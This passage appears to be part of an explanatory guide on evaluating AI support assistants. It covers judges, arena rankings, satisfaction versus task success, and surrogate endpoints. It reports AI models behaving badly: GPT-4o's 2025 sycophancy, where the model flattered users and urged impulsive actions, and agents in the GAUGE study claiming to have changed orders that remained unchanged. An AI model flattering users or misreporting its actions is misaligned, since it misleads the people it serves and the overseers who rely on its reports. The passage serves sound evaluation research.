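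An arena's ranking also depends on how its operators run it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed some companies' models far more often than others', which gave those companies more data on what visitors ask and prefer. In an experiment, training a model on arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar requests. A high arena rating may therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of requests that arena visitors make.

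Choosing the best of many results can mislead a support team too. If the team tests 20 drafts of a prompt that are all as good as A, with 1,000 independent comparisons each, the highest win rate among them will average about 53% by chance. If the team chose B this way, it should test B again on new requests before trusting the 56% win rate.

Arena visitors may also want different things than the company's customers do, and the visitors differ among themselves. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for 115 frequent voters on Chatbot Arena. Using the Bradley-Terry model, they found an average correlation of only 0.04 between a person's ranking and the overall ranking. But these people supplied about 59 requests each, spread over as many as 20 models, so their individual rankings are very noisy. A different rating method gave a correlation of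 0.43 from the same votes. The study is better evidence that a few dozen votes are too few to establish one person's ranking than that people's preferences have almost nothing in common.

The team could show both answers to some of its own customers and ask which they prefer. These voters would have real problems to solve, but they would vote before trying the advice, and their votes would not show how B performs once it is live. The result would also depend on which customers voted. Suppose novices prefer B 65% of the time because it explains every step, while experts prefer it only 35% of the time because they find it slow. If 70% of the voters are novices, B's win rate is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35%, or 56%. If only 30% are novices, it is 44%, and A wins. The team should therefore report the two groups separately and weight them by their shares of actual support requests. It may also find it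 best to give B to novices and keep A for experts.

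## Checking satisfaction against correctness and task success

Up to this point, automated scores have counted as good if they agreed with people's opinions, but people can be pleased with a wrong answer. The customer with the duplicate charge gave the assistant 5 out of 5, although the refund request never reached the billing system. A judge that predicted this rating would have been right about the customer's satisfaction but wouldn't have helped the support team find the missing refund. The team therefore needs to know whether satisfied customers also got correct answers and solved their problems.

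### Confident answers and missed errors

Two early studies, both of models far weaker than today's, found that readers often overlook errors in answers that sound good. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score, and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most and factual errors much less.

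The researchers also told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. They thought cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count cautious texts had fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

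Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality. This could mean that better answers also sound more confident, but the missed errors suggest that a confident tone makes readers less careful. These readers didn't need the texts for anything, so they had little reason to check them.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, tested people who were better able to check the answers. They gave 12 programmers questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Each question came with two unlabelled answers, one by a person and one by the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. The participants had 20 minutes and could run the code and search the documentation. They still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations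 had made wrong answers seem right.

The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. ChatGPT won only about 20 of the 56 pairs of ratings, so the gap between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. The participants also rated the human answers higher for correctness, 4.4 against 3.2 out of 5, so they did notice many of the errors. For a support team, it is more worrying that they missed errors 39% of the time. These were programmers whose only job for 20 minutes was to assess answers, and few customers will check a return policy that carefully.

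In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed an existing dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. The researchers also fact-checked a random 50 of the participants' conversations with language models. Only 12 contained responses with factual claims, and 9 of those 12 responses (75%) had at least one error. The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%, and the rate describes the models in that dataset, not current assistants, which make fewer mistakes of this kind.

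In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up, but few people know a subject that well. Users can also rate correct answers unfairly. One user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the accurate replies propaganda.

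### Pleasant conversations that solve nothing

Besides stating facts, a support assistant may change orders and issue refunds through *tool calls*, which are instructions to other software. Customers normally see only what the assistant says about these actions.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) at Amazon studied a common way of choosing between such assistants. A language model plays the customer and talks to each candidate, a judge scores the conversations, and the team releases the candidate with the higher score. The researchers tested 25 agents, built from models by six providers and run at different randomness settings, in about 3,700 conversations about shop orders and airline bookings. The test specifies what the company's records should look like at the end, so an agent's success can be determined almost entirely by checking a database.

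Three people then rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7 without knowing which agent had produced them or whether it had succeeded. The raters agreed well with one another, and two judges' scores correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.83, which is excellent by the standard of the earlier sections.

The raters found 40 of the 150 conversations satisfying, scoring them 5 or more. The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%) and in 86 of all 150 (57.3%), so a high rating didn't indicate whether the agent had done its job. Because only 40 conversations were satisfying, the 95% confidence interval for the 57.5% is wide, from about 41% to 73%. But the correlation between rating and success across all 150 was slightly negative, at −0.15, which makes a useful positive relationship unlikely. The raters' scores for clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better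 as indicators of success.

In one transcript, for example, a customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and told the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a small purple one. The agent checked the customer's identity, listed the options and reported that it had made both changes. The raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but one order was still unchanged.

The researchers also deliberately impaired an agent in several ways. In one version, they stopped every conversation after six steps, and the agent never completed a task. Raters still gave its conversations an average of 4.6, higher than seven of the eight versions that worked properly. Each average covers only a small number of transcripts, so the ranking is uncertain. But an agent that is polite and seems to be making progress can evidently get a good rating without completing any tasks.

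### Showing the judge what the agent did

Bodhwani and colleagues used two kinds of judge on the full set of conversations. One read only what the customer could see and rated how the conversation felt. The other also received the tool calls and the customer's goal, and its instructions prioritized following company policy and solving the problem.

| Rater | Evidence | Failures among conversations rated 5 or more | Failures among all conversations |
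|---|---|---|---|
| Three onlookers | Visible conversation | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Judge rating how it felt | Visible conversation | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Judge rating policy and resolution | Conversation, tool calls and goal | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The second judge halved the failure rate among the conversations it accepted. Over the whole range of its scores, the first judge separated successes from failures no better than chance, although its 32.7% looks like a modest gain.

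Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but the two judges also had different instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the tool calls. The improvement was smaller in the comparison that included the human raters, where the better-informed judge accepted 63 conversations, of which 30 (47.6%) had failed. That judge also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, even though it could see the tool calls.

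That judge was also strict. According to the paper's totals, it accepted 1,460 conversations, of which 1,168 had succeeded. About 2,200 conversations had succeeded in all, so it rejected nearly half of the successful ones. A support team could use a judge like this to look for failures, as long as the team didn't assume every low score meant a failure.

### Which agent is better?

The better-informed judge's average scores ranked the agents almost the same way as their success rates did, with a correlation of 0.94. Much of this agreement comes from the wide range of agents, whose success rates ran from 28% to 87%. The judge almost never ranked the worse agent higher when success rates differed by 10 percentage points or more. When they differed by less, it ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the confidence interval for the 31% runs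 from about 12% to 50%.

Some of the 27 pairs counted as wrong may not be mistakes. Each agent's success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the agent with the lower measured rate may be the better one. Bodhwani and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the result, because different scorers tended to get different pairs wrong. Averaging four judges didn't help, since the average also got 27 pairs wrong. Leaving a pair undecided when the gap between the two agents was within the judge's sampling noise reduced the error rate to about 15%, but this left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

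The support team's choice looks like one of these close pairs, since B leads A by only 0.2 points out of 5. If the judge can't reliably separate the two versions, the team has to find out how often each one solved the customer's problem.

Doing that for every small change would be expensive. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend first checking the judge fully against verified outcomes to learn which differences it can detect, then using the judge alone for routine changes large enough for it to detect. They advise repeating the full check when there is a specific reason to, such as a new judge, a new way of simulating customers, a different range of candidates, or a close contest like the one between A and B, instead of on fixed dates. They also tried to correct the judge's scores statistically, but the improvements disappeared on data they had not used to make the correction.

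The team can count for free how many conversations break off before the end. This count identified the deliberately impaired agents as well as the paid judge did. But 96.5% of the failures in the main set ended normally, often with the customer apparently content, so the count would miss them.

### What GAUGE says about real customers

In GAUGE, language models played the customers, and human onlookers rated the conversations. The researchers told the raters to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. This in effect asked them to ignore success, so it is not very surprising that their ratings didn't reflect it. A real customer would also know how many T-shirt orders were pending and could check the account afterwards.

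The same paper has a smaller test based on people's ratings of maths tutoring. Of the 31 conversations they rated 8 or higher out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. In one, the problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and got 10 out of 10. The paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers among all the tutoring conversations, so the result doesn't show whether high ratings were a useful sign of correctness.

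Evidence from people rating their own conversations, such as the Alexa users in Ferreira and colleagues' study, suggests a weak positive relationship. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked college students what they had wanted from their conversations with ChatGPT and how those conversations had gone. Satisfaction averaged 4.19 out of 5, yet the students did not get what they wanted in 23.1% of the 194 conversations. The failure rate was 2.5 times as high in conversations with several turns as in single exchanges, so a team that counted long conversations as healthy engagement would have misread them.

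The researchers identified these failures from the students' own notes and ratings, so the 23.1% covers only failures the students noticed. It doesn't show that satisfied students had failed without knowing it, but it does show that the average can be high even when many conversations go wrong.

The timing of the rating matters too. In *PersonaCUABench*, the agent failed some action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay, by the test's standard. Simulated users thought it had completed 56% of these failed tasks, but the figure fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. Customers who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are like the simulated users before they saw the changes, because they know only what the assistant told them.

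GAUGE is therefore strong evidence that a transcript can leave a good impression even when the agent hasn't solved the problem, and that a judge can reproduce this impression almost perfectly. It doesn't measure real customers' satisfaction, so a support team can't take the 57.5% as the share of its satisfied customers who still have a problem.

### The GPT-4o update

Real users' approval can mislead a company as well. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them to please them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

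Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of the model in areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and treated them as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". The results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like the model.

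Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy to check this. It had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable results from both the offline tests and the users. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

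In its early explanation, OpenAI said that several changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, where a company scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

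The A/B test was also not a fully independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the model was better. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test. The support team could make the same mistake without training a model. If it rewrites B's instructions until customers' ratings go up, those ratings are no longer an independent check on B. Bodhwani and colleagues give a similar warning about choosing versions by satisfaction and recommend also checking outcomes.

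After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to its testers' impressions. But its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. User feedback had also helped reveal the problem once many more people were using the model.

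The tension between immediate approval and later judgement extends beyond one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

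This is a correlation, and most of the study concerns potential harm because the researchers could seldom observe what users did next. But in some conversations, users came back and said they regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. A thumbs-up given at the time of drafting would have recorded satisfaction instead.

### What a success check misses

Approval is unreliable, but measuring only whether customers' problems were solved would miss how much effort it took them to get a solution. Two customers might both get their refund, one in two minutes and the other after spending 25 minutes with the assistant and giving the order number four times. A success check would record the same result for both, although the second customer may never want to use the assistant again.

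Task success also did not guarantee satisfaction in *PersonaCUABench*. When simulated users phrased requests in their own words and the agent met every requirement of the task, they gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time, and 25.9% of their ratings were 3 or lower out of 5. Sometimes people also care how an answer is delivered. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes simulated maths students who want a hint first so that they can try the problem themselves. All 20 assistants were worse at following this preference than at serving students who wanted a full demonstration. Giving these students a correct solution straight away would pass an accuracy test but take away their chance to work it out.

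An automatic check can misjudge whether a task succeeded. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an older user who was hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user rated it 5 out of 5. The check recorded a failure because its definition of success required a sent offer. In 138 cases like this, the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the check counted stopping as a failure. A support team would make the same error if it counted every refund conversation without a refund as a failure, since some customers only want to know whether they are eligible. Customers' accounts are often the best way to discover that the team has checked for the wrong goal.

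Many requests also have no outcome to check against a database. Most of the conversations Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sampled had no factual claims to check, because people were asking for things like recipes, places to visit or emotional support. In the survey, 23% of people asked for qualities such as friendliness and support, 22% for politeness, and 19% for answers that were easy to understand. These qualities are compatible with accuracy, and many people presumably want both, so an assistant that is accurate but rude or confusing would still fail them.

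Asking customers how satisfied they are after they have seen the result would catch some failures they miss at first, but not the wrong answers they never discover.

Neither measure can replace the other, then, and combining them into one score can hide the most useful information. Suppose the team follows up 1,000 customers of each version and gets these results:

| Customers | Version A | Version B |
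|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, problem solved | 560 | 540 |
| Satisfied, problem not solved | 140 | 230 |
| Dissatisfied, problem solved | 140 | 80 |
| Dissatisfied, problem not solved | 160 | 150 |

B satisfies 77% of customers and A satisfies 70%, but B solves only 62% of problems and A solves 70%. Averaging the two percentages makes them look tied, at 69.5% for B and 70% for A. The four groups are more informative. B leaves fewer customers unhappy after solving their problem, so it is probably easier to deal with. But 90 more customers leave B pleased with their problem unsolved than leave A that way, and these customers are the least likely to complain. The team would do better to find out why B's solutions fail and fix them while keeping B's manner than to release B as it is or go back to A.

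## Testing whether score changes predict effects on users

Suppose the support team's detector and judge match human reviewers' judgments on answers from both A and B, and B still scores better. The team has good reason to believe that B's answers differ from A's in the way the scores indicate, but it doesn't know whether customers will benefit. For instance, a judge could measure thoroughness perfectly while customers prefer shorter answers.

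To learn whether changes that raise the score also improve the outcome for users, the team needs past changes for which it has both the change in score and the result of a live experiment.

### Four levels of evidence

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an automated score valid.

| Level | Question | Evidence the support team could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | Does the judge agree with people about an answer? | Labels from reviewers and the judge on the same answers |
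| Whole systems | Does the score rank different systems as people do? | Rankings of several rival assistants by the judge and by customers |
| Users within one experiment | Does the score account for a version's effect on its users? | A grade and a satisfaction rating for each customer in an A/B test |
| Changes across experiments | Do changes that raise the score also improve the outcome? | The effect of each past update on the score and on satisfaction |

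The release decision depends on evidence about whether score changes predict effects on users across experiments. Most of the evidence in the earlier sections concerns single outputs or whole systems. For example, the correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled win rates and Chatbot Arena was calculated across models that differ far more than A and B do.

A score can predict which users are satisfied within a single A/B test and still be useless for deciding which updates to release, even if the test includes thousands of customers. The reverse is also possible, so a score that predicts poorly within a test can be an excellent guide to releases. In this invented example, the team has tested four updates, each affecting one kind of request, and a judge has graded every live conversation for thoroughness and clarity.

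| Update to answers about | Effect on thoroughness | Change in satisfaction per extra point of thoroughness | Effect on clarity | Effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a device | +0.1 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Tracking an order | +0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Diagnosing a fault | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Opening hours | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Within each experiment, thoroughness explains the update's whole effect on satisfaction. Once the team knows how thorough a customer's answer was, knowing which version wrote it doesn't help predict that customer's satisfaction. Customers want detail about a faulty device but not about opening hours. Thoroughness rose in all four updates, but satisfaction rose in two and fell in two, and the size of the rise in thoroughness didn't predict which way satisfaction would move.

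Now suppose that the clarity grades for single conversations are mostly noise, so that among customers using the same version, those with higher grades are no more satisfied than the rest. The average grade still changed by exactly as much as satisfaction in every update, so the team could have used it to make all four decisions correctly. Schultzberg uses a similar construction to prove that a score can predict which users are more satisfied without predicting how updates change satisfaction, and vice versa.

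### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients, usually because they are available sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drugs encainide and flecainide based on one such measurement, the suppression of irregular heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a later trial in which 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack received one of the drugs or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo.

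The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). His main criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once you know a patient's surrogate measurements, also knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Thoroughness meets this criterion in the example above. In *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials* (2002), Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues also point out a practical weakness. Prentice's criteria require a significant treatment effect, so researchers can't use trials that found none. A product team applying them would have to discard every A/B test without a clear winner.

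Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed measuring the relationship between a surrogate and the final outcome separately for patients and for trials. At the trial level, each trial is one point, which plots the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the final outcome. They judged the surrogate by the *squared correlation* between the two effects, which is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A single trial can't show how far other trials would fall from the line.

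The researchers tried this on treatments for advanced ovarian cancer. Four trials were too few data points, so they counted each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit, which brought the total to 50 units. A treatment's effect on how soon the disease progressed predicted its effect on survival very well, with a squared correlation of about 0.94. In a trial for an eye disease, the effect on vision at six months predicted the effect at one year with a squared correlation of 0.69, which they considered too low for vision at six months to be a reliable surrogate.

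A measure can predict individual patients' outcomes even when a treatment's effect on the measure does not predict its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses 12 trials of drug treatment before breast cancer surgery, with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery later had relapses and other serious events at 44% of the rate of the other patients. But treatments that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more of these events. Across trials, the squared correlation between the two treatment effects was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25.

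One explanation is that patients with less dangerous cancers tend to do well on both measures, whatever treatment they get. Similarly, a customer with a simple support question is likely to get a high-scoring answer and leave satisfied, whichever version replies. Another explanation is that doctors act on the surrogate result, giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours remain. A support team would have the same problem if its staff phoned every customer whose conversation scored badly. The worse version would lead to more calls, and its customers might end up just as satisfied.

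Guidance on new treatments now reflects this distinction. In *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) quote British advice that relying on patient-level association alone "is not sufficient".

### How noise hides a relationship

A product team can apply the same method to its own log of past A/B tests. In Schultzberg's invented log for a support assistant, the score is the share of sampled replies that a judge considers correct resolutions under company policy. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is resolved without a human agent or another contact within seven days. Both are in percentage points.

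The log contains estimates, and chance affects both columns. Suppose the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 across changes (a standard deviation of 2 points), and the limited number of test requests adds noise with a variance of 1. Then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, of the variance in the score column is real. The true effects on the outcome vary much less, with a variance of 0.09, and the limited size of each A/B test adds another 0.09, so only 0.5 of the variance in that column is real. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the log will show about

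0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

When A/B tests are too small, a strong correlation of 0.77 (r, not r²) can look like a moderate 0.49, so a team could easily abandon a useful score.

Schultzberg's correction subtracts the known noise from each column's variance before calculating the squared correlation. The log's two columns have variances of about 5 and 0.18, and their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is about 0.465. The uncorrected squared correlation is 0.465² ÷ (5 × 0.18), or 0.24. Noise accounts for 1 of the first variance and 0.09 of the second, so the corrected value is 0.465² ÷ (4 × 0.09), or 0.6.

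Noise would be a bigger problem if the team used satisfaction as its outcome, because most customers don't give ratings. If one in six replied, and they were typical of the rest, the noise variance in the outcome column would be about six times as large, at 0.54. With everything else unchanged, only 14% of that column's variance would be real, and the squared correlation in the log would be 0.07.

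The correction is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the true value. In Schultzberg's simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation in both columns, the typical error was about 0.17. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two columns are unrelated. These errors may be related if a judge grades the same live conversations that supply the outcome, since an unusually easy batch of customers would raise both figures. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, a true value of 0.6 was estimated as 0.86. Subtracting noise also does not correct for a judge that is less accurate on one version than on the other.

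### When to ship, reject or test

With the corrected figures, the team can calculate how likely a new change is to help users, given its effect on the score. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team ships a change without an A/B test if it is at least 90% likely to improve the outcome, rejects it if that chance is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

In the invented log, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. The slope of the line that predicts the outcome from an observed score change is the covariance divided by the variance of the observed score changes, 0.465 ÷ 5, or 0.093. So if a new change raises the score by *x* points,

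predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5)

The variance of actual effects around this prediction is 0.09 − 0.465² ÷ 5, or 0.047, so the standard deviation is 0.216 points. If the effects are normally distributed around it, the chance of an effect at or below zero is 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.277 points, above zero. Solving for *x* gives 2.94 when the predicted effect is 0.277 and −3.02 when it is −0.277.

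| Observed change in the score | Predicted effect on the outcome | Chance of no improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.00 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |
| +2.94 | +0.28 | 10% | Ship |
| +2.00 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Reject |

About 14% of changes would clear the upper threshold and 6% would fall below the lower one, so four out of five would still need an A/B test. About 5% of the shipped changes would bring no improvement, which is lower than the rate right at the threshold because most shipped changes score above it. If a better score had a true squared correlation of 0.9, the shipping threshold would drop to 1.85 points, but 57% of changes would still need an A/B test. With a squared correlation of 0.3, about 97% would need one.

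Schultzberg adapts the threshold from medicine, where Weir and Taylor describe the *surrogate threshold effect*. This is the smallest effect on a surrogate that would justify concluding that the treatment also improves the final outcome.

The support team can't apply the 2.94 threshold to B's 4-point lead over A in the share of unflagged answers, because the threshold comes from invented figures for a different score and a different outcome. The team would have to calculate its own threshold from its past experiments. Until it has enough of them, it has no basis for releasing B on the score alone.

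### When no change qualifies

For a test on real data, Schultzberg used the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of 32,487 experiments from 2013 to 2015. Upworthy, an American media site, showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg took the part of the archive set aside for exploratory work, removed experiments with faulty randomisation and headlines seen by too few people, and kept one headline change from each remaining experiment, which left 183 changes.

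GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. Even after correcting for noise, the squared correlation between score changes and click changes was only 0.023. Noise was not the main problem, since it made up about 7% of the variance in score changes and 26% of the variance in click changes. The rule required a gain of 134 points to ship a change, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, and it sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

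The rule should behave this way when a score carries little information about the outcome. The judge rated headlines on informativeness and was told to mark down those that withheld the point to get people to click, a tactic that may well work. The result therefore doesn't show that a language model can't predict clicks.

The 183 changes were also of ten kinds, such as adding or removing a particular feature of the text. The highest squared correlation for any kind was 0.15, but with only 9 to 27 changes per kind, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero.

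In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the same archive but asked the model to predict the click rate directly. They chose 417 experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. The model's predictions, averaged over ten attempts, showed a drop of 0.045 points, only 39% of the real one.

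Persson and colleagues then adjusted the predictions using real clicks from other experiments in the archive. The two best methods gave drops of 0.072 and 0.079 points. They say this closes the gap with the real effect, but the adjusted drops are only 62% and 68% of it. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. Asking about the outcome of interest probably helped. However, the study estimated the average effect of one kind of change, which is easier than predicting which of many changes will work. Persson and colleagues also warn that a good record on past changes doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones, which are the changes a team would most like to assess without an experiment.

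Predicting the winner of an individual A/B test has proved hard even for AI judges shown both versions. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick the winners of 330 real A/B tests of web pages from screenshots. Its chance-corrected agreement with the recorded winners was only 0.141. In 44% of the tests with a recorded winner, the difference between the pages was not statistically significant. On the tests with a significant result, agreement was 0.108, which could be due to chance. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with one another, at 0.74 to 0.88, but each one's agreement with the real results was only about 0.2.

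Fifteen human experts did no better. They agreed with one another at 0.53 but predicted the winners no better than chance. A judge that matched these experts perfectly would have passed every check on its agreement with people and still been no use for choosing a page. Dooskin's company sells tools for this kind of prediction, so it had little reason to publish discouraging figures unless they were accurate. However, the test used web pages rather than assistants, and a screenshot gives a judge much less information than a full conversation.

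### Mixed kinds of change and incomplete logs

The rule's most demanding assumption is that the next change will resemble past ones. Teams make many kinds of changes, and combining them can create a relationship between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose rewording the prompt has no average effect on the score or the outcome, while new models raise both by 6 points on average. Within each kind, effects on the score and the outcome are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the log has equal numbers of each kind, the squared correlation is 0.81. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between new models and rewordings, which the team could already tell apart, so the score can't help the team choose between two prompts.

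In one of Schultzberg's simulations, the true squared correlation was 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for another, and the estimate from the combined log was 0.27. A rule based on that log, with a limit of 5%, shipped about a tenth of the second kind, and 10.6% of those shipped changes brought no improvement. A separate rule for the second kind would have sent them all to an A/B test.

Separating the kinds of change helps only when the team can tell them apart. In another simulation, the score was more weakly linked to the outcome for one change in five, and the team could not tell from the log which ones. The estimate of the overall squared correlation was accurate, but 26% of shipped changes brought no improvement, exceeding the 10% limit.

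Separating the kinds also leaves fewer past experiments for each rule. Schultzberg's simulated rules stayed below the 5% limit on average, but about 20% of logs with 100 past changes produced a rule that exceeded it, compared with 13% of logs with 200 and 6% of logs with 400. A team that finished one suitable A/B test a week would need almost two years to log 100 changes, and by then the assistant and its customers might have changed.

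Many logs are also incomplete because teams ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an offline check. This narrows the range of score changes in the log, which can make a mediocre score look perfect. In Schultzberg's example, the observed score changes would have a variance of 1.5 in a complete log, of which 0.5 is noise. If the team tested only changes with above-average scores, the variance in the log drops to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves about 0.05, and dividing by such a small number gives a squared correlation above 1, which the method caps at 1, although the true value is 0.6. A team can correct for this if it knows exactly what the offline check was.

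### Losing track of the changes that ship

Once a team starts using the rule, it no longer measures outcomes for the changes it ships or rejects on the score alone. It runs A/B tests only for score changes in the middle range, so it may not notice if large score gains stop helping customers.

The relationship between score changes and effects on users can weaken when engineers learn what raises the judge's grades. They might add a confident closing summary to every answer because it reliably raises the grade, even if customers find it tiresome. The relationship can also weaken without anyone trying to exploit the score. In advanced bowel cancer, the squared correlation between treatments' effects on disease progression and their effects on survival was 0.98 in 10 trials from a period with few follow-up treatments. It was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest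 that such relationships may weaken as more treatments become available after the disease progresses.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes in each round and ships about 19 of them on the score alone. Partway through, the relationship between the score and the outcome changed so that, beyond a true gain of 2 points in the score, the average benefit to users shrank as the gain grew. The share of shipped changes that brought no improvement rose to 31%, about six per round, although the rule was supposed to limit it to 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

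The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that qualify for shipping anyway. The team can release these changes to most customers immediately and keep a small group on the old version, so the test causes no delay. When the simulated team did this for 40% of qualifying changes, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after the problem began.

These audits reduce the number of live experiments the rule saves. In the invented log, 14 of every 100 changes qualify for shipping and 6 for rejection. If the team audits 40% of those that qualify for shipping, the number that avoid a live experiment falls from 20 to about 14, made up of about 8 that ship and 6 that the team rejects.

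## What live product experiments have shown

It takes many A/B tests to build a log that pairs score changes with effects on users, so few teams outside large companies have one. Between March and November 2026, four large companies published five papers that report both automated scores and live results for AI products.

### Predicting engagement at Meta

Li and colleagues have the largest log, with 489 comparisons between a candidate version and a control, from 27 experiments on an assistant at Meta. They score both versions on the fixed test suite, using the classifier that estimates whether a user will return within six hours, and take the difference between the average scores. A formula combines this difference with three other facts about the versions to predict the effect on engagement over seven days.

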